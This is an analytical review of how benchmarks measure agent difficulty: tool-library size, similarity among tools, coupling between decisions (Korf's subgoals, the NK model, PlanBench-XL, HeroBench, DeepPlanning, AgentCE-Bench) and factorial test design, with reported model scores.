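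An experimenter can separate the difficulty of reading tool descriptions from that of choosing among tools by shortening the descriptions and keeping the tools the same. *Tool-Schema Compression Enables Agentic RAG Under Constrained Context Budgets* (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4. The model's accuracy stayed near 77% from 50 to 300 tools with either ordinary or compressed descriptions. At about 494 tools, the ordinary descriptions no longer fitted into the model's 200,000-token limit, and accuracy dropped to zero. With compressed descriptions, the model scored 90% with 500 tools and 100% with 800. The rise from 77% is odd and may mean that the larger tests were easier, but at about 500 tools, accuracy clearly depended on whether the descriptions fitted within the limit.

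*ToolDreamer* (2025) also found that performance stayed fairly steady as it added random irrelevant tools, up to a total of 50 for Qwen3 and 128 for GPT-4.1. It could not go higher because Qwen3 ran out of context and GPT-4.1's provider allowed no more than 128 tools. In *HumanMCP*, performance fell about ten points over a similar range, possibly because the models were weaker or the tools more confusing.

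The effect of a tool's position in the list can also help separate problems with reading from problems with choosing, because moving a tool doesn't change the choice. *LongFuncEval* (2025) lengthened tool lists to 65,536 and then 120,000 tokens. Nearly all the models it tested did worse, and the position of the right tool mattered more as the list grew. One model did badly when the tool was in the middle. GPT-4o lost very little, while Mistral-large lost up to 94% of its score. At least part of the decline in these models therefore came from difficulty reading the list.

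### Choosing between plausible options

If the difficulty lies in choosing, a task should get harder when the wrong tools look more like the right one, even if the number of tools stays the same. Choi and colleagues tested this with five levels of similarity, scoring how well each model's accuracy held up as tools were added. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 94.3 at the lowest level of similarity to 86.9 at the highest, but GPT-4o-mini's stayed near 90 and Llama3-8B's rose from 66.1 to 73.0. They report that similar tools did more harm on problems with longer chains of dependent steps, and that chain length mattered more than similarity.

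*CreativityBench* (2026), which asks models to find unusual uses for objects, found the opposite effect for similarity. Models did better when the unsuitable objects resembled the right one than when they didn't, although scores fell as the number of unsuitable objects rose from 3 to 12. The experiment grouped tasks by the objects they contained, so the tasks themselves may have differed in difficulty.

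Similarity is also hard to vary by itself. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) describes a good design for ruling out retrieval failures. The right tool is always in the list, and either random or similar tools fill the remaining places up to a fixed size. But it skips any case whose text exceeds the model's limit, so the larger lists leave out the tasks with the longest descriptions. The similar tools also tend to have shorter descriptions than the random ones. A difference between the two conditions could therefore come from how plausible the tools are, how much text the model must read, or which tasks remain in the test.

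Most of these experiments require only one correct tool call, so they test tool choice rather than planning. *MCPVerse* sorts tasks by length, which allows a rough check of whether a larger action space mainly makes planning harder. If it does, scores should fall most on the longest tasks. When the set grew from over 220 tools to over 550, Claude-4-Sonnet lost 30 percentage points on tasks of one or two steps, 20 on tasks of about five steps, and only 5 on longer ones. Qwen3-235B-2507 lost 20, 28 and 17 points on the same three groups. Neither pattern fits the prediction. The length of the tool list, about 140,000 tokens, is a more plausible explanation for failures on one-step tasks.

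### Planning with 1,665 tools

In *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to choose tools and work out the order in which to use them. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, each of which takes some kinds of information and returns others. For example, a tool might take the names of a product and a shop and return whether the product is in stock. To answer a customer's question, the agent may have to find an order number, use it to find something else, and continue until it reaches the answer. The shortest solution to each task takes between five and nine tool calls. The values in the database are invented, so the agent can't guess them.

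The agent never sees the whole library. It has at most 100 turns, and in each one it can search for tools, call one it has found or give its final answer. A search returns up to 30 tools. The agent can search for tools that use the information it has, tools that produce the information it wants, or tools that connect the two. Some tools are unreliable, and their descriptions include this fact.

The scores ranged widely:

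| Model | Correct answers | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3.1% | 51.7% |

The other four models, all smaller or older, scored below 3%. More than half of GPT-5.4-Mini's calls were invalid, for example because it hadn't yet found the tool or lacked the required information, so its score partly reflects a failure to keep to legal actions. Weaker models also tended to search forwards from what they had. Llama-3.1-8B made about 17 such searches for every one backwards from the goal, and across the ten models the relative frequency of backward searches correlated with accuracy (0.80). This doesn't show that searching backwards caused the stronger models' success, since they do many things better.

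Liu and colleagues also blocked some of the useful tools, always leaving at least one way to solve the task. When the agent searched for a blocked tool, it received a substitute that gave an error message, returned a wrong value without warning (such as "tuna" for the status of a refund), or did a related but different job. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to around 30% when one workable route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one. The last condition also lengthened the required horizon, so the drop to 11.4% doesn't measure the effect of blocking alone.

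Silent failures, in which a tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value, did the most harm. Agents used the wrong value in a later tool call after 42.2% of these failures, but they never used an error message as an input. Related but different tools rarely fooled the agents, making up at most 3% of the substitutes that any model called. Blocking made the tasks harder by reducing the number of plans that worked. The list of tools stayed the same length, so a count of listed actions doesn't capture this added difficulty.

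Liu and colleagues examined the failed runs to see whether the agents had failed to find the right tools. Before 78.0% of the calls that made no progress, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped, so failure to find tools was not the immediate cause of most of these mistakes. The agents may still have had trouble reading their history, because in 44.7% of the cases where a helpful tool was available, the agent had found it more than two searches earlier, and it may have been buried by then. But after agents had gone off course, a helpful tool reappeared in recent search results in 42.5% of cases, and they still often failed to choose it, which is better evidence of a problem with choosing.

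These percentages cover only failed runs. Agents that succeeded may also have made unhelpful calls with a better tool in view, so it is unclear how far such choices explain failure. PlanBench-XL also uses the same 1,665 tools throughout, so it can't show how accuracy depends on the size of the library. Running the same tasks with 100, 500 and 1,665 tools, and recording at each call whether a helpful tool had recently been in view, would test that.

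## Coupling: when early choices limit later ones

A task with many decisions and many options can still be easy if the decisions are uncoupled, so that the agent can make each one separately. In the five-day shop, finding the best plan takes 50 comparisons if the till resets every night and no stock carries over. If only cash carries over, with 200 possible balances, it takes at most 10,000, because the agent can treat all histories that leave the same balance as equivalent. If the best choice each day depends on the full record of earlier choices, the agent may have to compare all 100,000 plans. The difficulty depends on how much of the past the agent has to keep track of, as well as on whether the days are linked.

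A delayed consequence doesn't by itself couple two decisions. Suppose the till still resets every night, but an advertisement on Monday adds 10 to Tuesday's takings whatever the shop stocks. The agent should count that 10 when it decides on Monday whether to advertise, but it doesn't need to know what it will stock on Tuesday.

### How one choice can affect another

The simplest link between decisions is a shared limit. Money spent on Monday isn't available on Tuesday, and a traveller can't use the same hour for a museum and for lunch. The order of the decisions may hardly matter, since a traveller pays the same total whether they book the hotel or the train first.

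An early action can also change what later actions work on. In ChainSWE, for example, agents left a bug half repaired and then failed on other bugs in the same code. A budget affects later choices through a single number, but a change to a program can affect them in many ways, some of which the agent won't discover until a test fails.

Early choices also determine what the agent knows later. In RetailBench, an agent can judge a supplier's quality only after buying from it. Suppose a trial order loses 10, and the new supplier has an even chance of saving the shop 2 a day. The expected saving is 1 a day, so the trial pays off only if more than ten days remain and the agent acts on what it learns.

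Some choices remove options for good. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into a corner can't get it out, and a bankrupt shop can't reopen. An agent can repair a bad edit if it notices the mistake in time, but it has to look ahead to avoid irreversible mistakes. One large purchase in the shop can create all of these links, because it uses up cash, changes the stock, reveals something about demand and may lead to bankruptcy.

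### Work exposure and dependency depth

Peng and colleagues contrast two programming jobs: a hundred independent renames, and a database migration, which changes how a program stores its data. In the migration, each stage builds on the one before. The agent changes the schema (the description of the tables), then the storage code, then the interface through which other programs request data, and finally the client program that uses it.

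They propose two numbers to describe the difference. Work exposure is the number of stages that can be checked separately, which is 100 for the renames and 4 for the migration. Dependency depth is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage needs the one before it, which is 1 for the renames and 4 for the migration.

A failed rename leaves the other 99 intact, but a wrong schema can spoil everything built on it. A benchmark with partial credit would therefore deduct 1% of the marks for one failed rename, but could deduct all of them for a wrong schema. The compounding formula doesn't account for this difference. At 99% success per stage, it gives an agent a 37% chance of completing all 100 renames and a 96% chance of completing all four migration stages, which makes the renames look much harder.

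Steps in a job with a depth of 1 can still become linked while the agent works. Peng and colleagues note that the steps in repetitive work may come to depend on each other through a shared context window, the text the model reads at each call. In the running-sum tests, for example, planted errors made later mistakes more likely.

Dependency depth measures which stages have to come first, so it isn't quite the same as coupling. A treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next is deep, but if every clue has one obvious reading, the hunter has nothing to trade off. Shopping with a spending limit can involve coupling without depth, since no item has to go into the basket before another, but the best choice of each depends on the rest.

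### Goals that undo one another

Decades before language models, planning researchers studied a related question: whether an agent can achieve several goals one at a time without undoing any. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serialisable if at least one order makes this possible.

Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is on the table, and the agent has to build a stack with A on B and B on C. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it puts B on C first, the quickest way to do so leaves A under both. Korf points out that such conflicts in stacking problems come from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks. Adding the subgoal "C on the table" removes the conflict because the agent can then build from the bottom up.

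Korf observes that every published solution to Rubik's Cube temporarily moves pieces that are already in place. He examined a smaller cube with two pieces along each edge, which has 3,674,160 positions. They are at most 11 moves from the solution, and 8.76 on average. He then tried four measures of progress, such as the number of pieces in the right place. For nearly every value of each measure, the average distance from the solution was within 10% of 8.76 moves. The positions that looked closest to finished were further from the solution than average.

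The small cube requires few actions, but it is hard because an agent that judges each twist by visible progress gets almost no useful guidance.

Korf solved this by finding macro-actions that disturb the finished pieces, restore them by the end, and put one more piece in place. With these, a program can work through the subgoals in order. The resulting solution is longer, at worst the shortest possible length multiplied by the number of subgoals. Whether the agent can solve the cube one piece at a time therefore depends on the actions it has.

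### The NK model

Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, represent the interdependence between choices as a number, K. They used the model to study how antibodies improve through mutation, but it applies to any set of linked choices. Each of N choices contributes to an overall score, and its contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of K others. The model draws each contribution at random between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their average.

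With K = 0, each choice has one better setting whatever the others are, so an agent can improve them one at a time until it reaches the single best combination. With K = N − 1, changing any choice alters every contribution. Kauffman and Weinberger give an example with three yes-or-no choices (N = 3), each of which depends on the other two (K = 2):

| Settings | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
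| 000 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 011 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.70 |

Suppose an agent starts at 011, with a total of 0.53, and changes one setting at a time, keeping a change only if the total rises. Changing the second setting gives 0.50 and changing the third gives 0.43, so it changes the first and reaches 111, at 0.70. The agent is now stuck at a local peak, where any single change lowers the total: 011 gives 0.53, 101 gives 0.40 and 110 gives 0.63.

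The best combination is 100, at 0.83. To reach it from 111, the agent has to change both the second and third settings, but changing either alone lowers the total. The second setting should match the third, so the agent can't choose either separately.

Local peaks multiply quickly as K rises. With 16 choices there are 65,536 combinations, and Kauffman and Weinberger found these averages over ten random landscapes for each K:

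| K | Local peaks found |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 184 |
| 8 | 1,109 |
| 15 | 4,370 |

More coupling doesn't always lower the score an agent reaches. With 96 choices, step-by-step improvement ended at an average of 0.66 when K was 0, 0.71 when K was 2, and 0.58 when every choice depended on every other. When K was 0, agents reached the best possible score, but when K was 2, they got stuck on local peaks even though higher ones existed. Comparing the raw scores would therefore wrongly suggest that a little coupling made the task easier. Dividing each score by the best achievable one avoids this mistake.

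A designer can use Korf's property to check whether a list of subgoals has a safe order, and K is the number of other choices that affect each choice. Neither covers irreversible loss, since a player can always undo a turn of the cube and an agent can reset any NK choice. The basic NK model also leaves out information gained early, because the agent sees the correct total for any combination it tries.

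The NK model is still in use. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) uses it to simulate scientific communities, where changing one method can help or hurt depending on a team's other commitments. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tested language-model agents on an NK landscape, but only at K = 1. That setting isn't trivial, since Durrett and Limic's *Rigorous Results for the NK Model* describes many local peaks whenever K is at least 1. But testing a single value of K can't show how fast agents get worse as coupling increases, so that evidence has to come from less controlled tasks.

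### First steps that look good and lead nowhere

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested how much harm a short-sighted first choice does. Agents answered questions by moving through a network of facts, from a person or place named in the question to the answer. Every network contained at least one valid route, so missing information couldn't explain a failure. The experiment changed only the rule for choosing a step and kept the model, the agent framework and the scoring of steps the same.

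The single-step rule took the link that scored best at that moment. Beam search kept the eight partial routes with the highest scores so far. Lookahead simulated two steps before choosing. FLARE, the paper's own method, ran 16 simulations of up to three steps and used the outcomes to revise its estimate of the first step. It then took that step and planned again.

They also identified traps at the first step. A trap scored among the best immediate options but cut off the answer or made the route to it much longer, and at least one safe alternative was always available. The results, combined over three sets of questions, were:

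| Measure | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

Beam search kept more routes but didn't help agents avoid traps, because it ranked the routes by the same short-sighted scores. Simulating even two steps ahead cut the trap rate by more than half.

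These figures probably don't describe all the questions in the study. On one set, beam search took a trap 72.4% of the time and recovered from 11.1% of its errors. If those rates applied to the whole set, it could have answered at most about 36% of the questions correctly, but its reported accuracy was between 51% and 72%, depending on the model and framework. The trap rates may come from a subset of questions chosen because they contained traps, in which case they measure how each rule responds to a trap, but not how common traps are.

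In another test, Wang and colleagues chose the first step for the agent. When that step was correct, the rules performed equally well, which suggests that most of the difference between them came from that one choice. When the first step was a trap, every rule failed, but this is less informative because some traps put the answer out of reach by definition.

The routes were short, typically two to four steps in one set of questions and one or two in another. The study is therefore better evidence about coupling than about long tasks, despite its emphasis on long horizons.

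Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose option *a* scores higher than option *b*, but *a* leads to nothing and *b* leads to a reward of M one step later. An agent that chooses by immediate score picks *a* and gets zero, however large M is. Beam search also fails if there are enough options like *a* to fill the beam. Looking one step further solves this example, but an agent that looks k steps ahead can still miss rewards at step k + 1. In the worst case, over H steps, it loses at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ times the largest single reward. An agent that looks four steps ahead in a 21-step task could miss four such rewards.

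The proofs show that such tasks exist, but not that they are common. The study's wider claim, that step-by-step reasoning is not planning, also depends on treating reasoning as a rule that scores only the next step. A model that writes out its reasoning can consider later steps before it acts. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation where a plausible action can make the goal unreachable, an ordinary prompted agent succeeded 61.3% of the time and one using FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE's explicit search, a gap of less than one task in the 200 attempted. The main experiments used LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o models, so newer reasoning models may well take fewer actions that make the goal unreachable.

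### Choosing equipment and making it

In *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025), a model has to defeat a monster or make an item in a game world. Defeating a monster usually means working out which equipment would win the fight, then gathering materials and crafting whatever is missing. A simple bronze sword may need only mined and smelted ore, but better items need ingredients that the model has to craft first or take from other monsters. The model writes the complete plan as Python code before the game runs, so it can't correct mistakes on the way.

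The choice of equipment is strongly coupled. For each type of damage, the damage per turn is:

Damage = attack × (1 + bonus/100) − attack × (resistance/100)

Suppose the monster has no resistance, a fire sword has an attack of 20, and an air sword has an attack of 22. The air sword is better by itself. But a ring with a 25% fire bonus raises the fire sword's attack to 25 and doesn't affect the air sword, so the best sword depends on the ring. For combat tasks, the designers look for a set of equipment that is enough to win, but only if no item is removed.

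Crafting recipes create long chains of dependence, but once the model knows which items it needs, the recipes specify most of the remaining plan. The model still has to add up the materials needed across several layers of recipes and visit the right places in a workable order.

Anokhin and colleagues tested 25 models from 2025 on 180 tasks and recorded whether each failure involved the choice of equipment, the execution of the plan or both. The shares below are percentages of all tasks, for five of the strongest models with reasoning turned on:

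| Model | Success | Equipment errors only | Both | Execution errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 91.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 8.3% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 22.2% | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| o3 | 60.6% | 21.7% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 24.4% | 21.7% | 3.9% |

All five models made equipment errors on more tasks than they made execution errors, although carrying out the plan took far more actions than choosing the equipment. Choosing items that worked together seems to have been harder for them than following a deep chain of recipes. The comparison doesn't isolate coupling, because choosing equipment also requires more arithmetic and a search through many items.

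HeroBench's difficulty levels don't isolate coupling, because the amount of work grows along with the depth of the recipes. From the easiest level to the ninth, the average number of game actions rises from 40 to 663 and the number of distinct milestones from 6 to 39. Many of the actions are probably repeats, since each act of gathering yields one unit of material, but repetition doesn't explain the rise in distinct milestones.

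In an additional test on the hardest tasks, the character started with no crafting skill. The model had to plan enough practice on simple items before attempting advanced ones, so early actions determined which later ones were possible. GPT-5's success rate fell from 55% to 15%, and Grok-4's from 80% to 65%. If each condition had 20 tasks, which would fit these percentages, GPT-5 went from 11 successes to 3, which is unlikely to be chance. Grok-4 lost three successes, which could be chance. Practice also makes the plan longer, which may explain some of the drop. Adding attractive items that were impossible to craft made no clear difference to either model's success rate.

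### Whole trips and whole baskets

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on constraints that apply to a complete plan. The benchmark has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent looks up trains, hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes a schedule timed to the minute, with costs. In one sample itinerary, the travellers reach a museum at 08:37 and wait until it opens at 09:00. Staying longer at one stop can make the travellers reach the next after it closes or miss the train home.

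The shopping tasks include coupons, so choosing a more expensive item can lower the total. For example, suppose a coupon takes 50 off any basket of 300 or more. The cheapest suitable shoes cost 180 and the cheapest jacket costs 110, for a total of 290, which is too low for the coupon. A jacket that costs 125 brings the total to 305, which the coupon reduces to 255. The choice of jacket therefore depends on the shoes, because the cheapest jacket is the right choice only if the shopper isn't buying them.

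The best model, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, scored 85.8 on average on the travel tasks, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. Zhang and colleagues see this gap as a sign that agents struggle to combine individually correct actions into a coherent plan.

Compounding alone could produce a gap that large. The travel score covers eight areas of feasibility, such as opening hours and correct totals. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of these checks on average and met all of the traveller's personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If the checks were independent and the eight areas equally hard, it would get everything right in 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or about 31% of tasks, which is slightly below its actual rate. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning gives 11%, half its actual 22.7%. Coupling may still explain why an agent fails a particular check, such as one for overlapping activities,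 but the gap between the average score and the share of perfect plans isn't evidence of coupling.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on tasks of increasing difficulty. Travel scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven. Longer trips have more links between activities, but they also have more activities to get right, and one mistake on any day can fail a whole area. The shopping levels come closer to varying coupling, since the higher ones add constraints between items, first on price and then on coupon timing. Accuracy fell there too, but each new rule also gives the agent more to look up and calculate.

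The researchers then sorted the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping. The most common error was failure to optimise the plan as a whole, with 101 cases in travel and 52 in shopping. In travel, these cases only slightly outnumbered the 86 violations of unstated constraints, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left. The whole-plan category is also broad, covering both overlapping schedules and too many visits to the same kind of restaurant.

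Reasoning before acting often helped, but unevenly. With reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.5's share of perfect travel plans rose from 6.7% to 22.7%, while its share of correct shopping baskets stayed at about 45%. GPT-5.2 improved on both, from 0.4% to 35.0% in travel and from 8.6% to 54.2% in shopping. The difference between the two models suggests that "coupled tasks" don't all test a single skill.

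### Why coupling is hard to put a number on

Designers can count required actions and listed options, though the counts can mislead. Coupling has no obvious unit, because it depends on what counts as one decision. In the NK example, treating the second and third settings as a single choice with four options allows one change to lead from 111 to 100, so the false peak disappears. Treating all three settings as one choice leaves a single decision with eight options and no coupling, although each combination keeps its original score. Similarly, the shop can make one decision a week among 100,000 plans instead of five linked decisions with ten options each.

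Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, illustrate this with a salesman looking for the shortest route through a set of cities. If each change swaps two cities, a route's neighbours are the routes one swap away. Allowing a different kind of change gives each route different neighbours and may change which routes are local peaks, even though the set of possible routes stays the same. Peng and colleagues likewise warn that work exposure and dependency depth depend on how the designer divides the task.

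A good early plan can also remove much of the coupling. Suppose the programmer starts the database migration by writing down every field name and data format that the four layers will share. If the programmer can then build and test each layer against that document, the four stages no longer depend on one another. Work exposure rises from four to five, because the document is an extra stage, but dependency depth falls from four to two. Most of the remaining difficulty is in writing the document. An agent that skips it faces a more tightly coupled task than one that writes it, even though both received the same instructions.

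Removing coupling can simplify decisions but also rule out some options. If the shop divided its 100 into five daily allowances of 20 and planned each day separately, it could not buy the option that costs 40 and earns 20 the same evening.

Planning theorists also disagreed about what interactions between subgoals depend on. *A Candidate Set Based Analysis of Subgoal Interactions* (1996) contrasts Korf's approach, based on the possible states of the world, with later ones based on the kind of planner. It proposes looking instead at which complete plans each subgoal's partial plan still allows.

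Counting links also doesn't show how much each one matters. A designer could measure that by comparing the result of the best plan with that of a short-sighted rule. In the NK example, an agent that always makes the best single change ends at 100 from five of the eight starting points and at 111 from the other three. Its average score is 0.78, which is 6% below the best score. In the shop, an agent that makes the most profitable single purchase on Monday has earned 50 by Thursday instead of 60, or 17% less.

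Even this number depends on the rule the agent follows. An agent that considered two changes at a time would always reach 100, so its loss would be zero. The method also requires knowing the best plan, which a computer can find among eight combinations or 100,000, but not for a year of running a shop with hidden demand. For larger tasks, designers have to rely on estimates, such as those from the simulated play that Shadarevian and colleagues used to measure temporal contingency in their generated betting games.

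## Varying one axis while holding the others fixed

A designer can test whether coupling matters, even without a unit for measuring it, by building two versions of a task that differ only in coupling. The shop, for example, can run for five days or fifty, and the owner can either reset the till each morning or let the cash carry over. A test that includes all four combinations has a factorial design, in which every level of one axis appears with every level of the other.

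Suppose the designer tested only two versions, one lasting five days with a till that resets daily and one lasting fifty days with cash carrying over. If the score fell, either change could be the cause. Adding a fifty-day version with a resetting till would isolate the effect of length, but only for a shop whose days are independent. With a fourth version, five days with cash carrying over, the designer can check whether extra length lowers the score more when cash carries over. If it does, the axes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other.

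A factorial design also uses each run in more than one comparison. With 20 runs of each of the four versions, the designer can compare the 40 short runs to the 40 long ones, then use the same 80 runs to compare the 40 that have a resetting till to the 40 that don't.

### Why collected tasks leave gaps in the design

Tasks collected from real work rarely cover every combination of levels on the three axes. Long programming jobs tend to touch many files and have stages that rely on earlier ones, so few long jobs have independent stages. In WGSR-Bench, the action space grows along with the campaign. Some combinations can't exist, since a task with only one decision has no other decision to couple it to. The number of tasks needed also grows quickly. Five levels on each of three axes make 125 combinations, and 20 tasks for each would total 2,500.

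*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents with tools on live servers and sorts its tasks by the number of tools they require. Across 24 models, accuracy was 39% with one or two tools, 23% with three or four, and 13% with five or more. The paper calls length the dominant difficulty axis, but accuracy also depended on the kind of task. It was about 40% when the difficulty was confusion over a single tool, such as two tools with the same name, and about 14% when the agent had to choose among servers and combine several steps.

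The two breakdowns may be measuring the same thing, because a task about a single tool is usually short. As a hypothetical example, suppose that only the kind of task mattered, and that nine in ten short tasks were single-tool confusions while nine in ten long ones were combinations. Short tasks would then average 37% and long ones 17%, which would produce most of the reported fall without any effect of length.

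*PlanningBench* (2026) found that longer prompts were generally harder, but it did not control prompt length when constructing the tasks. Tasks with more checklist items were also harder, and stating more requirements probably takes a longer prompt, so the apparent effect of length may partly be an effect of the number of requirements.

### A schedule with gaps and decoys

Artificial tasks make it possible to test every combination of axis settings. Yang and colleagues did this in AgentCE-Bench, released in April 2026, originally as ACE-Bench. Each task is a schedule of five rows and seven columns with gaps to fill, and each gap has 25 candidates. The tasks cover courses, meals, shopping, travel, staff rotas and computer parts.

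In one course schedule with five gaps, the whole schedule must total at least 85 credits and cost no more than 10,895. One gap also requires a difficulty of at most 4 and a price of at most 460. Of the 25 candidates for that gap, 17 break the gap's own rules, seven are decoys that satisfy those rules but break a rule for the whole schedule, and one is correct.

The generator gives priority to decoys that break a constraint only after the agent fills later gaps. Suppose the spending limit is 1,000, the filled cells cost 800, and the right items for the two remaining gaps cost 90 and 100. A decoy costing 120 in the first gap brings the total to 920, which is within the limit. Adding the right item to the second gap then brings it to 1,020, which is over the limit.

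Before accepting a decoy, the generator tests it with every mixture of right items and decoys in the gaps it has already processed, and with the right items in all the later gaps. It accepts the decoy only if every one of these combinations breaks a rule. This leaves only one solution, because any schedule that contains decoys has only right items after its last decoy, so the test for that decoy has already ruled it out.

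It also means that a decoy is wrong whatever the agent puts in the other gaps. In HeroBench, by contrast, the best sword depends on the ring. The gaps are still linked, because the agent has to add up the rest of the schedule to tell a decoy from the right item. This coupling is narrower than in a real budget, where overspending on one item can make sense if the agent saves on another.

The agent can search a gap's candidates by attribute, place an item, and check whether the gap or the whole schedule satisfies the rules. Each check returns only yes or no. Searches and whole-schedule checks are limited so that the agent cannot try every combination.

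Yang and colleagues used 1, 5, 7, 11, 15 or 21 gaps and 0, 2, 4, 8, 10, 15, 19, 21 or 25 decoys. They generated one task for each of the 54 combinations in each subject, or 324 tasks in all. The 13 models, all with openly available weights, had these results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 84.9% | 234 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 75.0% | 156 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7% | 175 |
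| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.1% | 165 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 58.6% | 436 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 57.1% | 454 |
| GLM-4.7-FP8 | 46.9% | 191 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46.0% | 134 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 44.1% | 357 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.1% | 145 |
| MiroThinker-mini | 10.2% | 228 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.4% | 174 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.6% | 284 |

For models that could do some of the tasks, scores fell as either the number of gaps or the number of decoys increased. Results for single combinations are too noisy to show much more, since each combination has only six tasks, one per subject. At a true success rate of 50%, six tasks give a standard error of 20 percentage points. Because the design is factorial, averaging over decoys gives 54 tasks for each number of gaps and reduces the standard error to about 7 points.

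### Whether gaps and decoys vary independently

Yang and colleagues describe the two axes as orthogonal, and they are in the sense that every number of gaps appears with every number of decoys equally often. A lower average for 21 gaps therefore can't be due to those tasks containing more decoys. The axes are orthogonal in a stronger sense if adding gaps changes only the length of the task, which depends on how the generator distributes the decoys.

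The latest version of the study describes how decoys are allocated to gaps in two incompatible ways. In the description of the generator, the gaps share one pool of decoys. In an example with five gaps and 15 decoys, four gaps receive 7, 5, 2 and 1, and the fifth receives none. In the description of the experiment, every gap receives the full number. That can't be right at the highest setting, because 25 decoys plus the correct item make 26 candidates, and the list holds only 25.

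A shared budget is more plausible, although the combination of 25 decoys and one gap still doesn't fit. A shared budget also makes the generator's checks practical. If each of 21 gaps had ten decoys, the generator would have to check 11²⁰ (about 7 × 10²⁰) mixtures of earlier choices before accepting a decoy for the last gap.

On that reading, it is possible to count the schedules that satisfy every gap's own rules. These are the schedules an agent can't reject without looking at the whole:

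| Gaps | No decoys | Ten decoys, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 243 |
| 7 | 1 | 432 |
| 11 | 1 | 1,024 |
| 21 | 1 | 1,024 |

Without decoys, each gap has only one candidate that satisfies its rules, so adding gaps only adds work. With ten decoys spread across the gaps, going from one gap to five also raises the number of schedules the agent must tell apart from 11 to 243. Going from 11 gaps to 21 again adds only work, because each decoy is already in a separate gap. If every gap had two decoys instead, 21 gaps would allow about ten billion schedules.

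Even with the same setting, tasks can differ in how many schedules they allow. Dividing 15 decoys into groups of 7, 5, 2 and 1 allows 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 schedules. Putting three decoys in each of the five gaps would allow 1,024, and putting all 15 in one gap would allow 16. To vary only the work, a designer could keep the same decoys in the same five gaps and add more gaps with no decoys.

The evidence for each axis by itself is better. With no decoys, the number of steps three Qwen models took rose steadily, roughly in line with the number of gaps. With the number of gaps fixed at 15, the same models' scores fell as the number of decoys rose. Adding decoys made more of the listed candidates plausible but kept the list at 25 per gap, so a longer list can't explain the fall.

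The generator designs its decoys mainly to push totals over upper limits, such as a cap on total price, so the right item will often be the one that adds least to a capped total. An agent could therefore do well by always picking such items, without comparing whole schedules as intended, although it would sometimes break other rules, such as the minimum number of credits.

### What stays fixed when a task grows

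When a task gets longer, "holding the other axes fixed" can mean keeping either totals or rates constant. For example, a test could keep ten decoys in total or ten per gap, and only with ten per gap does the number of decoys grow with the task. The same choice arises with anything that happens at intervals.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, had agents collect three key fragments and leave through a door on grids of three sizes. The agent saw only a 5-by-5 window around itself, sometimes with errors. Hazards spread, moves occasionally failed, and some tiles had effects that the agent had to discover. Each model played 50 games on each size of grid, with these success rates:

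| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

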